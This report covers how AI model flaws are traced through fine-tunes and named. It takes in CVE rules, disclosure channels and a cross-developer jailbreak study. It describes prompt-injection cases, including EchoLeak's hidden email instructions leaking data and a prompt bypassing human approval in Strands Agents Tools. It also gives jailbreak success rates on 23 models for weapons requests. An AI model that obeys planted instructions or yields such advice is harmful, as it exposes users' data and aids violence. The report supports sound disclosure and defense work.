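A coordinator would begin by recording exactly which file has the problem. The base_model tags lead to 24 fine-tunes, with 11,925 downloads in total. Four use Safetensors, a newer format that stores only numbers and can't run code, while the other 20 kept the old format. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, though several produced warnings. A search for the model's name finds 594 references in 449 GitHub projects. Five of those projects also publish container images containing the model. Another search finds 82 Spaces.

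| Status | Items | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | The original PyTorch file | The scanner flagged this file |
| Possibly affected | 20 fine-tunes in the old format | They kept the format, but someone has to scan each file |
| Possibly affected | 449 GitHub projects, five of which publish container images | They name the model, but may not load the unsafe file |
| Possibly affected | 82 Spaces | Some load the model directly, and others may not |
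| Probably not affected | 4 fine-tunes in Safetensors | The format can't run code, provided that no old file remains beside it |
| Untraceable | Untagged derivatives, renamed or private copies, and closed products | No public record connects them to the model |

The items in the middle need individual checks. For example, Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks, refers to the model in a plugin for Hugging Face. The plugin is written in TypeScript, which can't load this kind of Python file without help, so it probably sends text to a copy of the model running elsewhere. In that case, whoever runs that copy is at risk, and a warning sent only to Activepieces would not reach them. Until someone has checked, a public record should list such a product as still under investigation.

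The coordinator could also look for undeclared fine-tunes among untagged models with the same design. The flagged model's name suggests that it began as a standard multilingual DistilBERT, which many other people have also fine-tuned, so the tester has to subtract the common base before comparing models. The coordinator would add any matches to the possibly affected items. The download count doesn't show how many items remain untraceable, because a single server may download the model thousands of times, and a product with a million users may come from one download.

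A different flaw in the same original model could affect a different set of models and products. Suppose a researcher found a phrase that made the original model rate any text as positive. The four Safetensors fine-tunes might then be affected too, since changing the file format doesn't change a model's behavior, and all 24 fine-tunes would need testing to see whether they had kept the flaw. Activepieces would be exposed even if it never loads the file, because its users would get the wrong ratings from the hosted copy. Any model trained on the original's ratings might also have learned the same mistake, with no tag, shared parameters or model name to connect it to the original.

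## Giving the flaw an identifier

Once a coordinator has a list of models and products to check, the companies responsible for them need a common name for the flaw. For software vulnerabilities, that name is usually a CVE identifier. Reports of an AI flaw often end up as separate tickets at separate companies. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately. If two of those companies later mention the flaw in their release notes, a hospital that runs a fine-tuned model can't easily tell that both notes describe the same flaw.

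### What the CVE rules count as a vulnerability

More than 530 organizations could assign CVE identifiers by August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). All of them must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The rules define vulnerabilities as weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in nearly the same words but also include safety policies. A jailbreak that produces advice on nerve agents violates only a safety policy, so it most likely falls outside the CVE definition.

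A rule that the program clarified in August 2026 makes jailbreaks even less likely to qualify. Under this rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a developer could reasonably apply it to refusal training and classifiers, which also miss some harmful requests. There are exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific errors in how a technique was built. A researcher with a universal jailbreak could argue that the safeguard is fundamentally ineffective, though the developer would presumably disagree.

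Other rules favor giving AI flaws an identifier. Numbering authorities can't base a decision solely on the type of technology, including AI. They may treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, which would seem to cover a model with a deliberate backdoor. They should assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available, and also when they can't decide after a good-faith effort.

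### Who may assign an identifier

The numbering authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the reported flaw is already public and the supplier declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, has another authority assign the identifier. If the flaw isn't public and the supplier decides it isn't a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the program's dispute process.

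Most people who upload fine-tunes are not numbering authorities, and some are impossible to reach. In many such cases, MITRE is the authority of last resort and accepts requests from whoever found the vulnerability. But it publishes records only for vulnerabilities that are already public, and it leaves the finder to contact the supplier. A vulnerability in a pseudonymous uploader's model could therefore get an identifier even if nobody is available to fix it.

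A supplier that finds a vulnerability in someone else's component must notify the component's supplier and let it assign the identifier first, if that supplier is a numbering authority. By analogy, a company that traces a flaw in its fine-tune back to the base model would notify the base model's developer. Even for ordinary software, it can be unclear who should assign the identifier. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Daniel Larson of CISA described this problem with vulnerabilities in dependencies and abandoned projects.

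### One identifier or several

Under the counting rules, the numbering authority first checks whether someone can fix one of two problems without fixing the other. If so, each problem should get its own identifier. If the authority can't tell, it should use a single identifier for both.

When several products have the same vulnerability, the number of identifiers depends on whether they share the faulty code. Ten programs that contain the same faulty copy of Log4j must share one identifier, but programs whose developers independently made the same mistake should each get their own. If the authority assigning identifiers isn't sure whether the products share the faulty code, it should assign separate ones.

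A product can also be vulnerable because of how it uses another product. If the other product can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. If it can't, a single identifier covers all the affected products.

These rules are hard to apply to models. A fine-tune has nearly the same parameters as its base, but it's unclear whether that means they share the faulty code. A distilled student may have none of the teacher's parameters and still copy its behavior. An authority that is unsure should assign separate identifiers, so it could number every fine-tune. For IBM's Granite 3.1 and its 146 declared derivatives, this could mean 147 identifiers for one inherited flaw.

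### What the CVE Program has said about AI

The CVE Program has not ruled out identifiers for models, but its working group now sees most AI flaws as problems in applications. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), participants at a spring 2024 workshop applied the proposed rules to sample AI problems and found no reason not to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models.

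By August 2024, an AI working group was discussing harder cases, as the CVE Program recorded in its notes for that month. The group considered whether poor output could be a vulnerability, and the case of an organization that applies a model trained on medical conditions to business problems. It also asked how to name the version of a service that changes every day. A session at that year's workshop for numbering authorities discussed models that write insecure code, according to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024).

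That December, a board member warned that outside organizations might decide the scope of AI identifiers if the program didn't publish guidelines soon (CVE Program, 2024). The working group then surveyed its members on which cases deserved an identifier and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2025). If even this group disagreed, two numbering authorities could easily reach different decisions about the same flaw.

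In October 2025 the group presented a draft playbook for companies that release AI products. The draft covered prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads model files. The CVE Program's minutes record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models.

So far, AI accounts for a small part of the catalog. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system labeled 1.57 percent (roughly 2,000) as relevant to AI and 0.52 percent (roughly 670) as adversarial AI. Shares this small are sensitive to classification errors, since wrongly labeling 1 percent of the other records as relevant to AI would add more than 1,200 to the 2,000. Tags would make AI-related records easier to count, and the CVE Program (2025) reported that in May 2025 the working group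 was arranging a session to define some.

### The case against CVE identifiers for models

NVIDIA, which publishes AI software and models, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVE identifiers belong almost entirely to the software around a model. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same general kinds of attack.

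NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and the website passes them to the database. The database works as designed, and the vulnerability is in the website, which should have checked the input. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is also working as trained, and that the application around it has failed to detect or limit hostile prompts. NVIDIA makes much the same argument about attacks that copy a model by querying it or extract its training data. If a model file runs malicious code when someone loads it, as the PyTorch files studied by Nguyen and colleagues could, NVIDIA blames the file format or the loading software.

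NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned training data. If an attacker uses it to plant a backdoor, the resulting weights are a particular file that people can track and avoid. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where models and data come from is often a better remedy.

OpenAI's CVE policy (2025) also excludes jailbreaks, along with hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs reports of them to separate channels. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, not to problems on its servers. This restriction leaves out much of what its customers use. It is also hard to reconcile with the CVE rules, which don't let authorities base the decision to assign an identifier solely on whether a product runs in the cloud. OpenAI could answer that customers couldn't act on a public identifier because they can't repair its servers.

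Anthropic became a numbering authority on July 28, 2026. According to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), it can assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes. Existing identifiers for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are for flaws in the software and refer to versions of it. For example, Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* lists CVE-2026-21852, a data leak that users can fix by updating to version 2.0.65.

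### The case for a common name

NVIDIA's comparison with databases is imperfect. Web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with standard methods that keep commands separate from data, but no equally reliable method exists for ordinary language. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* reproduces an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. According to the entry, a model often cannot tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

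Under the CVE rules, separate identifiers for each application make sense if there is a secure way to use the model. If no filter can make it secure, the rules for shared functionality point toward a single identifier for the model itself. Anthropic's new classifier succeeded against the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, which suggests that some jailbreaks can be remedied well enough at the application level, at least by operators who can build such classifiers.

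Models also differ in how vulnerable they are to the same jailbreak. Tan and colleagues' prompts for Llama 2 13B usually failed on models fine-tuned from other base models. A company that runs a Llama fine-tune therefore learns more from hearing that a particular jailbreak works on Llama 2 13B than from knowing that models can be jailbroken. The company may not be able to repair the model, but it can add a filter, remove a dangerous tool or switch to another model. The CVE rules recommend an identifier when people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk, as this company does.

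Zafran's *No CVE No Problem The Dangerous Blind Spot in AI Security* adds that defenders find it harder to write detections and mitigations when researchers describe the same problem differently. Zafran is a security company, so it has some commercial interest in this argument, but the point seems right. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, also from a security company, says that poisoning and evasion attacks fall outside CVE's scope and calls for connecting the existing system with new efforts to catalog AI risks.

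NVIDIA makes a good case that the CVE catalog is the wrong place for most jailbreaks. They don't violate a security property in the usual sense, and thousands of entries for chatbots giving bad advice would make the catalog harder to use for people deciding what to patch. But each jailbreak still needs a shared name, which another catalog could supply.

### How the existing entries work

NVIDIA's approach works well for prompt injection identifiers when an application has its own version numbers. GitLab, a platform for software developers, had a vulnerability that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The record for CVE-2024-3303 in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, 17.7 up to 17.7.4, and 17.8 up to 17.8.2. A GitLab administrator can check the installed version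 and update it without knowing anything about the language model inside.

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents, had a more dangerous flaw. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves an action, and then run Python code on the agent's computer. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-78379 and lists version 0.8.5 as the fix. Amazon could repair the approval step in its own code, whatever model the agent used.

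EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the hosted service Microsoft 365 Copilot, received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential data through a web address that the browser loaded automatically. Microsoft repaired the service on its own servers and published the vulnerability in June 2025.

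Customers had nothing to install, but they could use the identifier to ask Microsoft whether the problem was solved and to look for signs of an attack. Under its policy, OpenAI would generally not issue one for a comparable problem on its servers. The identifier is less useful beyond Microsoft's products. Another company's assistant might be open to the same trick because its model also obeys instructions in retrieved emails, but a record for Copilot wouldn't cover it.

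At the other extreme, CERT/CC published a note in March 2020, VU#425163, about a weakness in a whole class of machine-learning models. According to the note, an attacker who can influence the input to a classifier trained by gradient descent can make it give wrong answers. Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks, so the warning applied to a very large number of products. The note gave people a common reference for a real problem, but an operator couldn't use it to learn which version was safe. NVIDIA objects to identifiers for this sort of entry, which restates a general property of models. A CVE record would also have to name at least one product as affected or possibly affected.

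Two cases from 2019 fall between these extremes. Researchers built a copy of the model behind Proofpoint's email filter by collecting the scores it gave to messages. The problem received the identifier CVE-2019-20634, and the remedy was to reveal less information, as Cattell and colleagues describe. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the bypass, but it received no CVE identifier. Proofpoint's filter revealed information that could be withheld, while Cylance's detector misjudged files, a kind of error that the current rule on imperfect detection would usually exclude from receiving an identifier.

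### What happened when libwebp's flaw was filed under Chrome

A record that names the wrong product can mislead people even when the flaw clearly qualifies for an identifier. In September 2023, researchers from Apple and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported a serious vulnerability, which attackers were already exploiting, in libwebp, a Google library that displays WebP images. Google fixed its Chrome browser on September 11 and published CVE-2023-4863, which listed it as a flaw in Chrome.

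Many other programs contained libwebp, including Firefox and desktop applications built with Electron, a framework that includes Chrome's engine. Their users could read the record, see that their Chrome was up to date, and wrongly conclude they were safe. Scanners that relied on the named product could also miss the flaw in these programs. Apple had also published an identifier, CVE-2023-41064, for an image-handling vulnerability that researchers soon linked to the same flaw.

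Two weeks later Google published another identifier, CVE-2023-5129, this time for libwebp. The program rejected it within days as a duplicate, and the original record gained a reference to libwebp. Meanwhile, security teams had to work out whether they faced one flaw or two, and whether a product patched for one identifier still needed a patch for the other.

Current rules require products that share vulnerable code to share an identifier, so Google should have widened the original record from the beginning. The rule that lets a component's supplier assign first wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because Google supplied both Chrome and libwebp. Somebody had to recognize that the flaw was in the library and name it in the record.

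The same mistake is easy to make with AI models, because people usually use them through products. If a tester jailbreaks a tutoring app and files the flaw under the app's name, operators of other products that use the same model won't see it. Filing everything under the base model could make the record too broad, like the first one for Log4j.

### Other ways to number AI flaws

Several other catalogs already assign numbers to AI problems. They record different kinds of things, so one jailbreak could appear in all of them under different names.

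The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a community project, publishes reports, which describe particular failures with evidence, and vulnerability entries, which describe broader ways in which AI systems fail and can draw on several reports. Each has its own number, such as AVID-2022-V001 for a vulnerability. Entries can name the developer, the deployer and the model or system involved. AVID suits model flaws better than CVE does because the failure doesn't have to be a security problem. But an entry usually gives the precise model version only if it is part of the model's name.

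The bug-bounty program 0DIN publishes an entry for each jailbreak technique it accepts. *Public Disclosures* has a field for affected models, so one entry can cover models from several developers. But six of the top ten entries rely on fiction or role-play, and it's hard to say how different a new story has to be to count as a new technique. 0DIN also showed only 92 entries to the public and hid another 795, which paying customers could see early. Someone who runs a small fine-tune and isn't a customer could see only about a tenth of the catalog.

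MITRE's ATLAS assigns identifiers to much broader categories of attack method. All jailbreaks of language models come under one technique, AML.T0054, although MITRE gives case studies of particular attacks their own identifiers. A security team can use the categories to plan which kinds of attack to test for, but not to look up which model versions are affected.

A CWE number identifies the underlying type of mistake. MITRE added one AI-related category in version 4.16 of the catalog (MITRE, 2024). That version includes CWE-1427, which covers applications that don't properly handle input they pass to a language model. The GitLab and Amazon vulnerabilities are filed under CWE-1427. The category doesn't list affected versions, but the CVE records filed under it can.

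| System | What gets a number | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A vulnerability in one or more products | Usually named |
| AVID | A reported failure, or a broader type of failure | Names the model or system, often without a separate version |
| 0DIN | A jailbreak technique | Has a field for affected models |
| ATLAS | A category of attack, or a case study | Not listed for a category |
| CWE | A type of weakness | Not listed, except in linked CVE records |

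Cattell and colleagues have proposed a catalog, "Common Flaws and Exposures," that is closer to what derivative models need. It would be a counterpart to CVE for machine-learning flaws, including those that aren't vulnerabilities. Its designers would still have to decide what counts as one flaw.

### One jailbreak in five products

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model called Heron 2. A law firm fine-tunes it into Heron-Law, and an education company fine-tunes it into Heron-Tutor. A startup distills Heron 2 into Wren, a small model built on a different base model. DeskHelp, an office assistant, uses a hosted copy of Heron 2 and adds its own filter.

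A researcher finds a jailbreak that makes Heron 2 write convincing fraudulent emails. The people who maintain the record decide to count a model as affected if the jailbreak works at least 1 percent of the time, and they arrange tests of all five models.

| Item | Test result | Affected status |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 | 44 successes in 100 attempts | Affected |
| Heron-Law 1.0 | 39 successes in 100 attempts | Affected |
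| Heron-Tutor 1.3 | No successes in 299 attempts | Not affected, at the 1 percent threshold |
| Wren 1.0 | 12 successes in 100 attempts | Affected, possibly for a different reason |
| DeskHelp | 31 successes in 100 attempts, then none in 299 after a new filter | Fixed |

If the maintainers give the technique a number, all five items share one identifier. It could also cover unrelated models, which helps if the cause is a weakness common to many developers' training. But attackers can keep rewording a jailbreak, and someone would have to decide when a variation needs a new number. DeskHelp's operator might also block only the reported wording and call the technique fixed, even though a slightly different prompt still works. And since a technique has no version or owner, users would need a separate list to find out whether their product is affected.

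Giving each affected model its own identifier produces four, for Heron 2, Heron-Law, Wren and DeskHelp. Each has a clear owner and version. However, the law firm could search for its own model and miss a useful remedy listed under Heron 2. A school that uses Heron-Tutor would find no entry, and couldn't tell whether the model had passed the test or nobody had tested it. CVE rules don't allow a record that lists only unaffected products, so a model that passed couldn't have its own record.

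The maintainers could instead give an identifier to each safeguard that failed. Heron 2 and Heron-Law would share one for the refusal training that Heron-Law inherited. DeskHelp's filter would have its own, and so would Wren's refusals, if Wren got them from its own base. This option comes closest to the CVE rule about problems that people can fix separately, and each developer would know what to repair. But outsiders often can't see which safeguard failed. A tester who gets DeskHelp to write a fraudulent email may not know that it has a filter, so the first report would often have the wrong identifier. The jailbreak also works on DeskHelp only if both layers fail, so its customers would have to follow two identifiers for one problem.

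A single record for the shared behavior, with a status for each item, gives users the most direct answer. The school would find Heron-Tutor marked as not affected, with the version, the date and the number of attempts. The law firm would find its own model listed beside the base and see that DeskHelp had solved the problem with a filter. The record could also link to the 0DIN or ATLAS entry for the technique and to any CVE identifier. If the jailbreak also made DeskHelp send out a customer's private files, for example, that leak could have its own CVE identifier.

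Keeping the record accurate would take work. If Granite 3.1 and its 146 declared derivatives each needed 299 attempts, the testers would have to run and score 43,953 attempts, and repeat some whenever a model or filter changed. They could save effort by relying on operators' own results, but an operator that wants to avoid bad publicity could test carelessly and report its product as unaffected. The maintainers would also have to decide whether Wren belongs in the record. If its failure has a separate cause, they should give it its own record and link the two, much as the CVE rules let authorities split an identifier that turns out to cover two vulnerabilities.

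The CVE Program faces a version of this problem in ordinary software. Its records can mark products as affected, unaffected or unknown, but according to the program's minutes, the record format couldn't show how a downstream product inherits a vulnerability from an upstream component. The board planned a pilot to test the missing fields. The program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes the resulting trial, which ran from April to July 2026 and let suppliers add their own products' status to a record about someone else's component. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers still made it hard to match vulnerabilities to downstream products.

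Model developers could borrow the format without waiting for the CVE Program to accept jailbreaks. They would need a precise way to name each model file, since "Heron 2" could mean the original, a 4-bit copy or a version the developer quietly replaced. Every entry should start as "under investigation", even for derivatives that seem certain to have the flaw, and change only after someone tests that version.

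## Getting the report to everyone affected

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models usually has to tell each company separately, and some companies have no suitable place to send the report. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, had this problem in September 2025. While working on ways to detect covert misbehavior by AI agents, he found he could turn one of his research tools into a universal jailbreak. He needed two or three hours to make it work reliably on one model. Within about three days, he had confirmed that the same prompt worked unchanged on three of the four leading models he tried.

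### One jailbreak and 23 models

Barton-Cooper later tested the prompt on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another AI model scored each answer for how specific and convincing it was, and he counted only perfect scores as successes. Where he could, he tested a model twice, once with it answering immediately and once with it reasoning first.

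The results depended heavily on the developer and the age of the model. The jailbreak worked on nearly every request with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models, but never with Anthropic's newer Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 complied with 99.4 percent of the requests when it answered immediately and 23.5 percent when it reasoned first. The rates for the newer Kimi K3 were about 20 percent and zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was weakest on cyberattacks, where it complied with 26 of the 29 requests when it answered immediately and 19 when it reasoned first.

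Filters outside the model probably explain part of the difference. In its reasoning mode, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing for any of the 179 requests, which suggests that a separate system blocked them. Each figure comes from a single run scored by an AI judge that can make mistakes, so small differences mean little, but neither problem could explain a gap between zero and nearly 100 percent.

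Several of the most vulnerable models are open-weight, including Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 Maverick and those from DeepSeek, so someone also has to warn the people who run copies and derivatives of them.

Barton-Cooper began reporting the jailbreak in September 2025 through whatever channels he could find. In October he wrote to xAI (now SpaceXAI) at its email address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that he attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Newer Grok models resisted the jailbreak much better when he tested them, but nobody has confirmed that the company acted on his report.

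### Which developers accept jailbreak reports

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a formal route for reporting jailbreaks, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | OpenAI must accept the researcher, who signs a confidentiality agreement |
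| Anthropic | A bounty program for the same weapons | Much the same |
| Anthropic | A separate program for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no payment and no confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | Its bounty program excludes problems with models |
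| Meta | No formal route | Its disclosure program excludes jailbreaks |

Anthropic's jailbreak reporting program for cyberattacks is much more open than its program for weapons. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure more than the severity of the risk, since Anthropic opened the program after the government suspended Fable 5. Safety also justifies more secrecy about biological weapons, because a leaked method could help someone kill a great many people, but this is hardly a reason to stop a researcher from privately telling another developer about a jailbreak.

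Researchers not accepted into either bounty program have no safe official way to report a jailbreak that gets a model to give advice on weapons. Some programs run for only a month or two and cover a single product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they had to contact people they knew inside the companies to get attention, which most researchers can't do. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, has no guarantee that a developer will act on a particular finding.

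### How a confidentiality agreement can block a second warning

Anthropic's weapons-related program bars participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A researcher who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI under these terms and then discovers that it also works on Kimi K2.6 might break the agreement by telling Moonshot or a law firm that runs a fine-tune of Kimi. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the legal position as ambiguous, which is probably enough to stop a cautious researcher from telling either one.

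OpenAI could pass on the warning itself. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share this kind of information, so a report to OpenAI could reach Anthropic or Google. Nobody outside the Forum knows how often members use the arrangement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures. Moonshot isn't a member, and neither are most of the people who fine-tune models.

Confidentiality agreements serve a purpose, because a working prompt for weapons advice would be dangerous on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs. They want exceptions that let researchers notify governments and other developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. The exception for other developers would need to include people who run derivatives. Otherwise, a researcher could be allowed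 to warn Moonshot but not the law firm.

Strict terms also drive some people away. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, perhaps without pay. Some jailbreakers post their findings on X instead, where attackers can read them as soon as developers do.

Testers who don't depend on a bounty can set their own disclosure terms. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of the most serious flaws, but keeps its freedom to publish. The policy treats universal jailbreaks much like software vulnerabilities and puts most other problems with a model's behavior in a separate category. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy, so more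 testing organizations may adopt similar terms.

### Why most AI companies leave jailbreaks out

A jailbreak report may also concern a smaller company that has built a product on someone else's model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined 264 companies that sell AI models, applications and development tools, covering policies up to August 2025. The researchers found no public reporting channel at 36 percent of them. Forty percent paid bounties, 16 percent accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8 percent gave little more than a contact address.

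Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. These companies generally accepted problems that resemble ordinary security failures, such as access to another customer's data. Prompt injection was eligible in 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned it, and copying a model through its answers was eligible in 9 of 10. Jailbreaks were eligible in only 3 of 11. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern among the leading developers.

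Google argued that it handles jailbreaks separately because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. It also said that the risk of abuse is often inherent in a product's features, and that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. The researchers still counted Google among the nine companies most supportive of AI vulnerability reports, because it explains clearly what it accepts and how it judges severity.

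The argument about the user's own session makes sense when a chatbot insults someone who asked it to, but not when a jailbreak could help someone make a chemical weapon, because the victims would be outside the session. Google is probably right that nobody can prevent every jailbreak, but a developer can block a particular one, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google could reasonably worry about paying for thousands of trivial variations, but it could limit a program to universal jailbreaks or to the most dangerous subjects.

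Google's alternative is a set of reporting tools inside its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way for the user to describe the method that produced it. These tools may help Google notice common complaints, but they are a poor way to report a universal jailbreak, because the harmful answer is only one example of what the jailbreak can produce.

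OpenAI said in a policy from the same period that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty because they aren't separate defects that it can fix directly. Meta cited problems that researchers can't reproduce consistently. Both are real difficulties, but they affect how a company should assess a report more than whether it should accept one. OpenAI has since shown this by running a bounty for jailbreaks that produce weapons advice.

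Companies that build on someone else's model may be unable to fix its flaws themselves. The researchers recommend that such a company either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or say publicly which models it uses, so that people who find flaws can report them to the developer directly. Either step would help reports about a product reach the developer of its base model. Someone would still have to warn the companies whose products use the same model.

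### Twelve forms for the same flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run four, and the others belong to coordinators, government bodies and public databases. Each company accepts reports only about its own systems. Three of the four company systems accept only reports of vulnerabilities, and the fourth is OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content. Most of the databases accept reports about any company's systems, but their staff can't repair anyone's model.

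Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: Anthropic's vulnerability form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Nine provide a way to make a report public, and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organizations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

The forms also differ widely in the information they collect. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven fields, four of them required, while the form for MITRE ATLAS has 53, 15 of them required. Short forms are easier to complete but leave more work for the recipient. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and sometimes the reporter's location. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.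 Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to, although recipients consider this essential for deciding how quickly to act.

If Barton-Cooper had wanted to inform all seven developers, he would therefore have had to find each one's channel, work out whether it accepted jailbreaks, and rewrite much of the same report. Many researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about some of the existing channels. Others asked them where to report a flaw that affected several companies, and the answer was often to submit several different forms.

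### One report sent to many recipients

FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre and colleagues built, lets a person write one report and send it to several organizations. The form first asks whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the flaw does involve child sexual abuse material, the tool stops the ordinary report and directs the person to specialist authorities, since sending or even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

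The reporter then identifies the system and describes the flaw. Only six fields are required, but the reporter can add reproduction steps, success rates and plans for publication. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organizations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the model and the kind of flaw. The reporter chooses recipients from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators, and the tool sends the report by email or directly into their systems. The reporter can also download the file and send it without using the tool's distribution list.

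One destination is VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff and the Software Engineering Institute's AI Security Incident Response Team review the reports sent there. If a report warrants it, they contact affected companies and can publish a note, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

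This removes a lot of duplicate work, but the tool can't make a developer read or answer the report. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and their comments led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues still want to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

FLARE-AI also doesn't yet handle derived models. If a reporter names Kimi K2.6, it can suggest Moonshot and suitable coordinators, but it doesn't identify the developers who have fine-tuned the model. Longpre and colleagues leave to future development the handling of flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's service. The base_model tags on Hugging Face could identify some of these developers, and because Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI, using the tags seems a natural next step.

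### What CERT/CC has done with jailbreaks

CERT/CC has staff who can look for other affected companies and contact them, which a form can't do. In the summer of 2023, the Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, saw a need for a specialist AI response team. Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented the team's early lessons at a security conference the next year, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

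Staff at the institute had also examined how warnings about AI flaws reach the people who need them. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Spring found no clear line of communication between the academics who study flaws in machine learning and the people who run systems that use it, and suggested that CVE identifiers might help create one. McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI project, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who report a flaw in one system tend not to look for it in other companies' products.

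CERT/CC gives its notes their own numbers, so it can act on a jailbreak without first settling whether it deserves a CVE identifier. In January 2025 it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a note about a jailbreak of a single product. Cullen, who wrote the note, included a reply in which OpenAI thanked the reporter, Dave Kuszmar, and described its continuing work against jailbreaks.

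Three months later CERT/CC handled a broader disclosure. Kuszmar and another researcher, Jacob Liddle, had each reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) lists eight services affected by the first jailbreak and seven by the second. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak low in severity on its own but considered them more worrying because they worked on so many services. The note records when CERT/CC notified seven companies before publishing it on April 25.

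| Company | Notified | Notice before publication | Statement | Status for the first jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
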